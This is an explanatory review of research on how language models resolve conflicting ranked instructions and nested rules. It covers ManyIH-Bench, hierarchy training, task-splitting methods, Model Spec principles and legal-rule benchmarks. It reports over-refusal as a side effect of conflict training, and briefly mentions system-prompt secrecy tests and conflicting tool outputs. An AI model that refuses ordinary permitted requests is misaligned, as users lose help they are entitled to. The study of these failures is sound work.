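These tests mostly rely on roles that developers build into a model during training, so the ranks are few and fixed. ManyIH-Bench, which Jingyu Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, puts the ranks in the prompt instead. Each ranked instruction has a number, and the prompt begins with a note to follow as many instructions as possible and, when instructions conflict, to follow the one with the lower number.

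The benchmark has 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, the model writes a short Python function while following style rules, such as those for indentation, quotation marks and variable names. Each coding prompt has 12 style rules, all with different ranks. The rules fall into four groups and conflict only with others in the same group. Six rules survive. The other 426 tasks come from the prompts of 46 real AI agents. These tasks contain 19 instructions on average, of which about 13 survive, and have at most seven ranks. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every surviving instruction. In coding tasks, its code must also pass the tests for the function.

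The table shows scores for six of the 13 models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | All tasks | Coding tasks | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 59.0% | about 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 60.9% | about 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 41.0% | about 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 51.3% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 39.1% | about 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 8.4% | about 5% |

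Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best overall score, but GPT-5.4 leads on the coding half, and the largest Qwen model does at least as well as Gemini on the agent half. Newer releases did no better on coding, with GPT-5.5 scoring 53.9%, GPT-5.6-sol 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 50.4%.

Models can score this low even if they usually choose the right instruction. GPT-5.4's code passed its tests in 89.7% of the coding tasks and met all six surviving style rules in 67.9%. A model that met each style rule independently 94% of the time would meet all six about as often. On the agent tasks, a model that met each of 13 instructions independently 87% of the time would pass only about 16% of tasks, close to GPT-5.4's score. Some of the agent-task failures would occur even without conflicting instructions, but we can't tell how many because those tasks have no conflict-free version.

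The agent tasks also have weaknesses. A language model wrote the conflicting instructions and the checks for them. A reviewer found that 81 of 100 sampled checks matched their instructions, 11 were unclear and eight were wrong. Jingyu Zhang and colleagues infer that a score of at least 80% is possible. But 81% is a rate per check, and one response often has to pass several checks, so the highest possible score on the agent tasks could be lower.

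Assigning ranks at random also produces odd requests. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a list of class names. The instructions that take priority tell the agent to leave at least two problems unsolved, mark each with a comment in the code, and show no user code. It is hard to see how a checker that reads only the response could confirm both the comments and the absence of user code. The model may fail such a request for reasons unrelated to comparing ranks.

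### More tiers or more conflicts

Jingyu Zhang and colleagues made two easier versions of the coding tasks to test whether additional ranks make the task harder. All three versions have four groups of style rules and six surviving rules, so the model has to follow the same number of style rules in each.

| | 6 tiers | 8 tiers | 12 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style rules in the prompt | 6 | 8 | 12 |
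| Surviving rules | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average number of conflicting pairs | 0 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Average prompt length in words | 215 | 237 | 288 |

Accuracy fell between six and 12 tiers for every model, by amounts ranging from 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 12 changes measured (two for each of six models), 11 were declines. Qwen3.5-9B's drop is misleadingly small because its accuracy was already low at six tiers. If the 12-tier scores are those in the main results, Qwen3.5-9B fell from about 15% to 8% and Sonnet from about 63% to 39%, so Qwen3.5-9B lost a larger share of its accuracy.

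This experiment shows that conflicts hurt performance even when the number of rules to follow is constant. It cannot show that more tiers hurt performance, because the number of conflicts rises with the number of tiers. The prompts with six tiers have no conflicts, so the model can answer correctly without using the ranks. Sonnet still failed more than a third of those prompts, so ordinary coding and style errors account for part of its low score.

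A better comparison would keep the same 12 rules and change only their ranks. Ranks matter only within a group, so every surviving rule could have rank 1 and every losing rule rank 2. The conflicts and the correct code would stay the same, and the text would be nearly the same. Any difference in accuracy between this version and the original would come from the number of tiers.

The benchmark also leaves out conflicts in which an additional rank would add a step. In the agent tasks, all the instructions in a group exclude one another, so the model only has to find the highest-ranked instruction in each group. It never has to work out that an instruction still applies because the higher-ranked instruction it conflicts with has itself been overridden.

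### Reasoning effort

Accuracy depends heavily on how much the model reasons before answering. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort, one of the largest effects in the study. This may be because a model needs to write down which rules take priority before it can write code that follows them.

The two Claude models are only an apparent exception to this. They did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, but the "none" setting did not measure their performance without intermediate steps. Jingyu Zhang and colleagues found that with reasoning turned off, Claude resolved each conflict in the visible part of its response before writing the code. At low effort it stopped doing so, and its hidden reasoning did not make up for the loss until effort was higher.

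Longer reasoning did not always lead to higher scores. Qwen3.5-397B typically wrote about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-5.4, but its coding score was about 20 points lower. Much of the extra text was repeated checks that did not change the answer.

### The notation for ranks

ManyIH-Bench can also give each instruction a value instead of a rank, with the highest value winning. This doesn't change the correct answers, but on the coding tasks it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 2.3. Qwen3.5-122B gained 5.9 points, but only because its code passed the tests more often; it followed the style rules slightly less well. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with values, at 46.8%, so even the best score depends on the notation. The order of the models hardly changed.

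In a second experiment, Jingyu Zhang and colleagues changed each value by at most three without changing their order. Average accuracy changed by less than five points for every model, but GPT-5.4 went from pass to fail or from fail to pass on 16.4% of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so on 8.0%.

A model that only compared the values should give the same answer both times. But language models can give different answers even to an identical prompt, and the study reports no repeat run with unchanged values, so some answers may have changed anyway. For Qwen3.5-4B, 16.4% of test results also changed, although privilege values have nothing to do with whether a function passes its tests. For GPT-5.4, only 3.0% of test results changed, compared with 16.9% of style results. Sensitivity to the exact numbers is a more plausible explanation there, though style results may simply be less stable in general.

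### The comparison with two tiers

Jingyu Zhang and colleagues conclude that skill at following two tiers of instruction priority doesn't carry over to many tiers. Their main evidence is that OpenAI reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on two-tier tests, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% on ManyIH-Bench. This compares different models on very different tasks. The two-tier tests include keeping a system prompt secret, which a model can do by declining a single request. A ManyIH-Bench task typically requires the model to follow several instructions at once after setting aside those that are overridden, and about half of the tasks also require working code.

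Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*. They set system messages, user messages and tool outputs against one another in pairs, using conflicts over formats, tasks, personas and access to a protected system. They divide the score with a conflict by the score without one, which removes most of the effect of task difficulty. GPT-5 kept more than 95% of its score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 61%, and Qwen3-30B about 20%.

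The same calculation is possible for one model in the tier experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept about 62% of its conflict-free score when the prompt had 12 tiers and about ten conflicting pairs. That is no worse than its predecessor did with one conflict between two levels. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that many tiers are especially difficult, since Sonnet seems to have already had trouble with two.

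GPT-5's result is more compatible with a real gap. Even so, if errors are independent, a model that resolves 95% of separate conflicts correctly would resolve all four in a prompt only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so independence alone would explain part of any drop from one conflict to four. To show that skill with two priority levels doesn't transfer to 12, a study would have to test the same model on the same rules with each number of levels.

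### Training and how far it generalizes

Developers can train models on conflicting instructions. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Mini, using reinforcement learning on tasks so simple that the model would nearly always succeed if it chose the right instruction. A high-ranked message might require a certain word or valid JSON. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with this requirement, and a program checked whether the response met the requirement. The average score on 16 benchmarks, some unlike the training tasks, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

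The gains depended on which ranks were in conflict. In realistic conversations, accuracy rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% for conflicts between developer and user. For conflicts between system and developer, it stayed at 86%. The conflicting messages in training came from low-ranked roles, so the model may have learned to discount messages from those roles rather than to compare any two ranks. That would not help when both sources are normally trustworthy.

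Training of this kind can also teach a model to refuse too much, since refusing is an easy way to avoid breaking a high-ranked rule. The model must still learn to follow instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. Without these examples, the average score on tests of unnecessary refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

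Zheng and colleagues trained models to reason about conflicts between instructions before answering. They took 7,192 prompts with a checkable rule in the system message and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to contradict the rule. Reinforcement learning on these prompts raised Qwen3-8B's score on the conflicts in IHEval from 46.5% to 63.5%. The model scored 45.3% when trained without the reasoning and 54.0% when trained only on prompts without a contradiction. Qwen3.6-35B already scored 91.0% with the note in the prompt, and training added only 1.5 points.

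Qwen3-8B's training carried over unevenly to new kinds of conflict. Its accuracy on conflicts in longer conversations, which were absent from training, rose from 40.6% to 84.5%. On conflicts involving tool outputs, a third priority level also absent from training, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 38.7%. Zheng and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the method extends to more levels, but a gain of about five points is weak support because the model still gets most of these conflicts wrong.

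Another approach splits the work into separate steps. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, first list the individual instructions and use a language model to find the pairs that conflict. A solver, a program that searches for the best solution under logical constraints, then chooses which instructions to keep. Each instruction has a weight of

weight = Bᴷ⁻ᴬ

where A is 0 for a system instruction, 1 for a user instruction and 2 for anything else, K is the depth of the hierarchy, and B is a large number. If B is 100 and K is 2, the weights are 10,000, 100 and 1. The solver finds the set with the greatest total weight that contains no conflicting pair. With these numbers, one system instruction outweighs 99 user instructions, but the solver still keeps every user instruction that causes no conflict.

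The solver compares ranks without error, but the results were mixed. On one type of conflict with a tool output, it improved Qwen3-4B from 1.0% to 77.0%, though asking the model to reason step by step reached 80.0%. On formatting conflicts between system and user in a single exchange, the solver raised accuracy only from 33.5% to 33.8%. The remaining failures must come from listing the instructions, noticing that they conflict, or writing an answer that respects the solver's choice.

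Shu Yang and colleagues also used the solver's choices as training data, teaching models to prefer a correct answer over an incorrect one. Qwen3-4B reached 47.6% on the same formatting conflicts, and Llama 3.1 8B improved from 13.8% to 41.9%. However, after training, Llama's accuracy at identifying the language of a text under compatible instructions fell from 95.4% to 47.9%.

Training may also generalize poorly to new kinds of conflict. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six pairs of constraints and tested it on the other two. The improvements were inconsistent, even though training and testing used the same writing tasks.

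For hierarchies with more ranks, a developer could try to cover every pair of ranks in training. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this for five levels: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data from tools. They built training examples for each of the ten pairs, plus 1,000 examples that contain at least three conflicts at once. They also made the training signal stronger when the ranks were far apart and when the instruction under threat ranked high. This improved Llama 3.1 8B's obedience to the ranks and halved its unnecessary refusals compared with the standard version of the same training method. Training on five levels instead of three gave broader coverage but less specialization.

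A set of k levels has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve levels would have 66 pairs to cover in training. Training also cannot include every rank that a prompt might define for the first time. A model that had learned to read two ranks and compare them would not need an example of every pair. These training studies tested at most five levels, so they do not show whether any of their methods teaches that skill.

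## Breaking a deep task into shallow steps

Training a model on every depth or every pair of ranks it might need to handle takes a lot of data and compute. A developer can instead have the task split into shallower steps. For example, a rule with six levels of nesting can become six steps of one level each, so that no step is deeper than the model's training examples. The methods differ mainly in whether a prompt, a program or the model itself splits the task.

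### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model first break a problem into simpler ones and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. The model got examples in its prompt but no further training. One of their tests was SCAN, where Lake and Baroni's networks had failed on long commands. For "look around right thrice and walk", the model first lists four shorter commands and then translates them one at a time:

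| Command | Translation |
|---|---|
| look right | turn right, look |
| look around right | (turn right, look) × 4 |
| look around right thrice | (turn right, look) × 4 × 3 |
| walk | walk |

Joining the last two results gives 25 actions, more than any training command in SCAN's length test requires. A version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of that test right when given eight examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, compared with 16.2% when given the translation examples alone.

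In both cases the model wrote repetitions as multiplication and a program expanded them, so the model never had to write out dozens of actions. This shorthand avoids the early stopping that hurt Lake and Baroni's networks, but it can't explain the gap between the two scores. The method also needs a capable model, since two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76.0% and 60.7% with it. SCAN's length test doesn't vary depth, so the result isn't evidence about depth.

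Ordinary sentences are harder to split. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that the same phrase in a CFQ question can need different translations depending on the rest of the question, so a model can't translate each phrase separately. In their version, dynamic least-to-most prompting, the model parses the sentence through a series of prompts. The system then builds a sequence of simpler but complete sentences and picks worked examples that match their parts. The method scored 95% on CFQ, with about 45% fewer errors than the best earlier system, and 99.2% on COGS.

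The COGS score is more informative about depth, because some of its sentences have 12 nested that-clauses. The system uses one prompt to extract the outermost that-clause, then applies the same prompt to the result until no that-clause is left. For example, "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" becomes "Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced", which then becomes "Lucas saw that the cat danced", and finally "the cat danced". Even if every error on COGS fell in one of the two depth categories, accuracy in that category would be above 80%, compared with almost zero for the original COGS networks.

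Drozdov and colleagues made the test easier in two ways. They used logical forms without variables, which removes the numbering problem that Wu and colleagues found, and they added any missing closing parentheses before scoring, so the model was not penalized for an error that deep nesting makes more likely. They also wrote the parsing prompts separately for each data set, so the model did not have to work out how to split a sentence.

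### Locate and replace

Zhiyuan He trained networks to evaluate Boolean expressions by repeatedly finding a part that is ready to solve and replacing it with its value. For example, "1 0 1 OR 1 NOT OR AND", which means "1 and ((0 or 1) or (not 1))", has four operators and three levels of nesting.

| Round | Expression | Parts ready to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 OR 1 NOT OR AND | 0 1 OR = 1, and 1 NOT = 0 |
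| 2 | 1 1 0 OR AND | 1 0 OR = 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 AND | 1 1 AND = 1 |

Each round removes one level of nesting. A network called the locator estimates where solvable parts end, and a program cuts the expression there. In the first round, this gives "1 0 1 OR", "1 NOT" and "OR AND". A second network, the replacer, rewrites these pieces as "1 1", "0" and "OR AND", and the program rejoins them.

After training on expressions at most five levels deep, this method got 66.7% right at depth 12. A network that answered in one pass got 51.8% at that depth, little better than guessing. The method's result is better but still poor. If any mistake reduces the final answer to a random guess, about a third of the runs had no mistakes, which implies a success rate of about 91% per round. Deeper expressions are also longer, which adds to the difficulty. In a separate test at length 20, the position encoding that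 the locator uses reached 96% accuracy.

Zhiyuan He supplied most of the procedure by hand. He chose to work from the inside out, marked the solvable parts in the locator's training data, and wrote the program that cuts, joins and repeats. The program also reverses each piece so that the solvable part comes first, which makes the replacer more accurate. These choices mattered, because a network that looped without separate locating and replacing fell to zero accuracy by depth eight. The experiment shows that networks can learn a one-level step and apply it repeatedly, with some loss of accuracy, but not that they can learn how to decompose an expression.

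### Running the same layers repeatedly

A depth-recurrent transformer, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers repeatedly inside the network, and a user can choose more repetitions for a harder problem. It doesn't need a program to split the task or write any intermediate text.

In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a recurrent model trained on Boolean expressions of depths 1 to 8 stayed above 90% accuracy up to depth 14. A standard transformer with about six times as many parameters did slightly better, averaging 97% on untrained depths compared with 95% for the recurrent model. Repetition reduced the number of parameters needed for this task, but it wasn't necessary for generalizing to greater depth. Zhiyuan He's standard GPT-2 models did far worse on similar expressions. The two studies used different training depths and position encodings, and either difference could explain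 the discrepancy.

Repetition did matter when the task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. After training on paths of one to five links, the recurrent model solved paths of up to eight links and fell to chance accuracy at ten. The standard transformer dropped to 77% at six links and to chance at eight. The recurrent model's design lets information cross only one link per repetition, so a path of eight links needs at least eight repetitions.

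Scoring the model's answer after every repetition during training, rather than only after the last, made generalization worse. A wider version of the model got 84% of ten-link paths right when training scored only its last answer, but performed at chance when training also scored the earlier ones. After one repetition, information from a distant point cannot have arrived yet, so the model probably learned to guess from cues such as the number of links in the network.

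Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained models to combine stored facts, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". Depth here is the number of facts in the chain. A standard transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, where it is no longer available for the second step. A recurrent model passes through the same layers repeatedly, so it can look up the fact at any step. Recurrent models trained on chains of up to 12 facts could handle up to 19, but only with more passes through the layers than in training.

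As the number of repetitions increased, these models' confidence in the correct answer rose and then fell, which limited how deep they could go. Kohli and colleagues therefore stopped the loop when the prediction was both stable and confident. The Boolean model did not have this problem with up to 24 repetitions. Repetition extended the depth the recurrent models could handle on the Boolean, path and fact tasks, but only to about 1.6 to 1.8 times their training depth.

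### Separate calls for separate subtasks

A model can also pass part of a task to a fresh copy of itself, which returns only the answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) call this a recursive model in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. Suppose the model has to compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The first call starts a second to compute square(double(2)), and the second starts a third to compute double(2). The third call returns 4, the second squares it and returns 6, and the first adds 1 to get 7. In an ordinary chain of thought, all of this work would stay in one growing text.

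Splitting a task into nested calls can exponentially reduce the context a model needs. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that if the model can read S tokens in each call, enough to include the whole input, nested calls can solve any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A single chain of thought of S tokens is limited to problems that take roughly S² steps. Unfinished calls are stored outside the text that the model is currently reading, so the total work can far exceed what fits in any one call.

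The model may need to nest calls extremely deeply to reach this power. If the nesting depth has a fixed limit, the model can solve no more than a model that periodically summarizes its own work. The total number of calls can also be enormous, especially if the model solves the same subproblem repeatedly. The theorem guarantees that a suitable way to split the problem exists, but it does not show how to find a practical one.

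Separate calls may also make a rule easier to learn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained two small transformers on the same worked expressions. One saw the full text of the solution so far, while the other saw only the current call. Both were almost perfect on solutions of up to 595 tokens, the maximum length in training. The table shows their results on longer ones.

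| Length relative to the training limit | Separate calls | One continuous text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| more than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

In a second comparison, the training solutions had at most ten levels of calls. The model that used one continuous text got steadily worse as the number of levels increased, while the model that used separate calls stayed accurate at more than twice the training depth. Solutions with more levels also tend to be longer, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of depth from that of length.

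The difference makes sense because a separate call receives the same input for double(2) whether it is nested two levels deep or twenty. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues prove that a model given only the current call stays correct on every subproblem it learned, regardless of the larger problem around it. The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems. It also doesn't cover calls that are themselves unusually long, which explains the decline in the bottom row of the table.

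A model that works in one continuous text can learn to rely on irrelevant parts of it. In one test, a value from deep inside the solution always matched the final answer during training but not afterward. The accuracy of the model with one continuous text fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value as its answer in 92.7% of cases. The model with separate calls still got 87.3% right, because the input to its final call did not include that value.

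The models in these experiments learned where to split a task by training on program-generated worked solutions. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a model the same way on the board game Go, using a four-by-four board, where it had to reproduce an exact search through possible moves. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search in 38.5% of cases, while a chain-of-thought model of the same size did so in 1.0%. Good examples of splitting therefore help a great deal, but the recursive model still failed on most of the longer searches.

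### Training a model inside a harness

Larger systems often use a harness, a program around the model that controls the input to each model call and what happens to the output. One harness, called a recursive language model, stores the input outside the model's context. The model writes code that examines the input, sends pieces of it to further model calls, and combines the answers.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that breaking up a task works when every call is "locally in-distribution", meaning it looks like something the model can already handle, even if the whole task does not. Suppose the task is to sort thousands of questions into categories and count them. The first call can write a loop that sends the questions to further calls in short batches. If the input becomes eight times as long, the loop makes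 eight times as many calls, but each batch looks the same as before.

Researchers trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, with and without a recursive harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and the test inputs had two to four million. With the harness, the model scored about as well on the long versions as on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short versions better but improved much less on the long ones.

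Training affected only the first call, which decides how to split the task. A harness that could run code but not make further model calls also generalized well on tasks that a short program could solve. Further calls were necessary when each item required judgment, as in sorting questions. With a different harness, Pi, the model learned to read fixed parts of the data and write out long lists by hand, which worked only while the inputs were short.

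The skill also carried over between subjects. For example, a model trained to rank documents by writing style got better at ranking mathematics questions. But training on the short tasks helped much less on eight harder benchmarks, raising the average score of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. Training it to imitate solutions to artificial tasks raised the average to 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had designed those tasks after studying each kind of benchmark and proposing a way to split it, so the model again learned where to split from examples.

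These tests mainly vary the length and subject of a task, and show little about nesting depth. Unlike a longer list, whose items the model can handle side by side, a deeper rule adds results that depend on one another. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab come closer to testing depth with chains of four tasks, in which solving one task unlocks the next. Their trained model completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks itself. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a new copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. The model therefore had to learn when to make recursive calls before they helped. The tasks were still separate problems, so even this test does not require nested calculation.

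### Errors across many calls

Splitting makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. The independence baseline for constraints applies to calls too. If each of k calls succeeds with probability q and one mistake spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

qᵏ

If a model gets each call right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 calls in a task right about 61% of the time. To get all 50 right 90% of the time, it would need to get each call right about 99.8% of the time.

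The formula closely fits the results of one experiment by Denny Zhou and colleagues, in which a model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, adding one letter per step. The predictions below assume that the model adds each letter after the first correctly 97.3% of the time.

| Words in the list | Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0% | 92% |
| 6 | 88.4% | 87% |
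| 8 | 83.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 78% |
| 12 | 74.0% | 74% |

The shape of a nested rule determines how quickly the number of calls grows with depth. With one call per operator and 99% success per call, a chain of five operators succeeds about 95% of the time. A balanced rule of the same depth has 31 operators and succeeds about 73% of the time. A balanced rule with ten levels has 1,023 operators and would almost never succeed. Boolean rules do somewhat better because later operators can cancel a mistake.

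Fewer, larger calls can therefore be better, as long as each stays within the depth the model handles well. In the nested plans, for example, models trained on eight levels needed far fewer calls than models trained on two. If a single call solves the whole task 70% of the time, replacing it with 50 calls that are each 99% reliable makes the system worse.

Checking intermediate results can recover much of the loss. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong results and never rejects a correct one, and the model retries once after each rejection. If the retry is right 99% of the time, the success rate per call rises from 99% to about 99.9%, and the chance that all 50 calls in a task succeed rises from 61% to about 95%. The gain is smaller if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

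Assuming that tasks succeed or fail independently can also overestimate how often a model completes a chain. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab built chains from tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time when given them separately. If the tasks were independent, the model would solve all four in a set of four about 90% of the time, even without the second attempt that the experiment allowed. The model completed only 55.2% of the chains by itself and 77.5% after learning to pass tasks on, so working through a chain caused errors that the separate tasks did not.

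### When the split is wrong

A system can answer each part correctly and still fail if it combines the answers wrongly. Denny Zhou and colleagues' best model got 13 SCAN commands wrong, and in seven of them it treated "after" as "and". In one of these seven, the model translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order.

A split can also leave out information that a call needs, or add calls that serve no purpose. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the recursive harness on two long-input tasks, allowing one or two levels of further calls. One task was to find a number hidden in a long text, which DeepSeek v3.2 did perfectly without the harness. Its accuracy fell to 85% with one level and 70% with two, and the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one case, the model was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear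 physics, possibly because a call received the question without the text.

The other task was to classify questions and compare how often each category occurred. DeepSeek's score on this task rose from 0% without the harness to 42.1% with one level, then fell to 33.7% with two. The rise overstates the benefit, because without the harness the model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. The drop amounts to fewer than two of the 20 test questions. Neither task has deeply nested instructions, so the study shows the downside of unnecessary calls rather than a limit on useful ones.

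The most serious error is a split that changes the meaning of the instruction. The refund rule has two readings, and if a system splits it according to the wrong one, every call can be correct and the decision still wrong. Checking each call separately would not reveal this error, so someone has to test the whole system on a case where the two readings lead to different decisions, such as a recent order without a receipt.

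## Writing complex rules for AI systems

People who write instructions for a model usually can't change its training, but they can choose how deeply to nest their rules. Developers rarely ask for deeply nested output. Mao and Chen based IFHierBench on a survey of 1,232 prompt templates from popular open-source projects on GitHub. A template is a prompt with gaps that a program fills in. Every template in the survey states at least one requirement for the output, and these requirements take up 46% of the template's text on average.

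About half of the templates, 606, require a specific output format such as JSON or a list. Of these, 411 contain nesting, but only 25 reach a depth of three or more, which is 4% of the templates with a fixed format and 2% of the whole sample. Mixed formats are much more common than nesting this deep, and 171 templates require at least two formats. Developers like these are therefore more likely to encounter an unfamiliar combination of formats than deep nesting.

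The survey provides little evidence about nested conditions, because it counts only the containers in the output. A refund policy with four levels of exceptions would have a depth of zero if the answer were plain text. GPT-5.4 assigned the depths, and Mao and Chen report no manual check of them.

### Published specifications

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, uses levels of authority in place of many written exceptions. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, root-level instructions can come only from the Spec itself. Below the root level are the system, developer, and user levels. Users can override user-level principles if they do so explicitly. Guidelines are weaker still, and context alone can override them.

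Without these levels, even a simple default, such as answering in the language of the question, would need several nested clauses. The rule might read: "Answer in the language of the question, unless the user asks for another, except where the developer allows only English, provided that this breaks no root-level rule." With the levels, OpenAI doesn't have to repeat such clauses in every rule. The model still has to work out which instruction takes precedence, and the models tested on ManyIH-Bench often failed to do so.

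Some exceptions remain in the text. One root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. The "even when" clause narrows the exception, since signs of a simulation are not an explicit instruction. A model that mistook this clause for a second exception would do the opposite of what OpenAI wants.

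In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as the reason that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz considers the order of authority essentially unchanged.

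OpenAI does not want models to use that judgment to choose whom to obey. In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argued that if models followed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI prefers a chain of command, even when some people dislike the result in a particular case. The October text warns that a model that reads instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides" what people really want replaces their judgment with its own. For example, the model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided not to send it.

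Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic grants that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and leave less room for manipulation. It still prefers judgment in most situations, because rules can't cover every situation and can do harm when a model applies them where they don't serve their purpose. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons.

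### Tests on laws and company policies

Neither document includes a test of how depth affects compliance. Laws and company policies are easier to test because questions about them often have a definite answer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena et al., 2026) contains 6,232 tasks, each with a set of rules, the facts of a case and a question. Some tasks give the model about 6,100 tokens of US tax law and ask how much tax someone owes. Others ask for the baggage fee under an airline's policy, or whether an immigration appeal succeeded.

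The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a computer then runs the program. In some tests, the model first sees examples of such programs. The table shows the best result among eight general-purpose models on the hardest tasks in each area.

| Area | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best direct score | Best score with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
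| Tax owed | 100 | 35 | 41.2% | 44.4% |
| Baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 37.8% | 90.8% |
| Claims about tax law | 276 | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give macro-F1, which weights the two possible answers equally. Random guessing would score around 50 on macro-F1. Most scores are uncertain by ten points or more because the hard sets are small.

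Dou and colleagues drew the hard tasks from those that o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once in two attempts each, then removed unclear cases by hand. This selection partly explains the low scores, and failure rates on ordinary cases should be lower. On the hard housing questions, direct answers from all eight models scored between 17 and 32, far worse than guessing. Random errors would not produce such low scores, so the models probably share a misreading of the rules, or some reference answers are wrong despite the human review.

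Much of the difficulty also has little to do with nesting. Dou and colleagues examined the tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed in every attempt with a program. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 90% of these failures. In baggage fees, most errors were in arithmetic or thresholds, and in tax calculations the most common error was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. The analysis has no separate category for missed exceptions, which could count as wrong rules.

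Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) look at exceptions more directly in *From Statute to Control Flow*. Their benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and corporate policies. The model has to identify the clauses in each provision and which ones override others. Depth is the length of the longest chain of exceptions, so an exception to an exception has a depth of two. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how many of the links between clauses the model got right.

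| Model | No exception | Depth 1 | Depth 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The scores are low even without exceptions, partly because a link counts only if the model also picks out the right pieces of text. The sharp break that Chen and colleagues report at depth two appears in GPT-5.2's scores, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost more at the first exception than at the second. They also report that depth matters after controlling for token count, though the scores in this table are not matched for length. The models reproduced the overall pattern of exceptions at least as well in deep provisions as in simple ones, so much of the loss came from attaching the wrong text to the right pattern.

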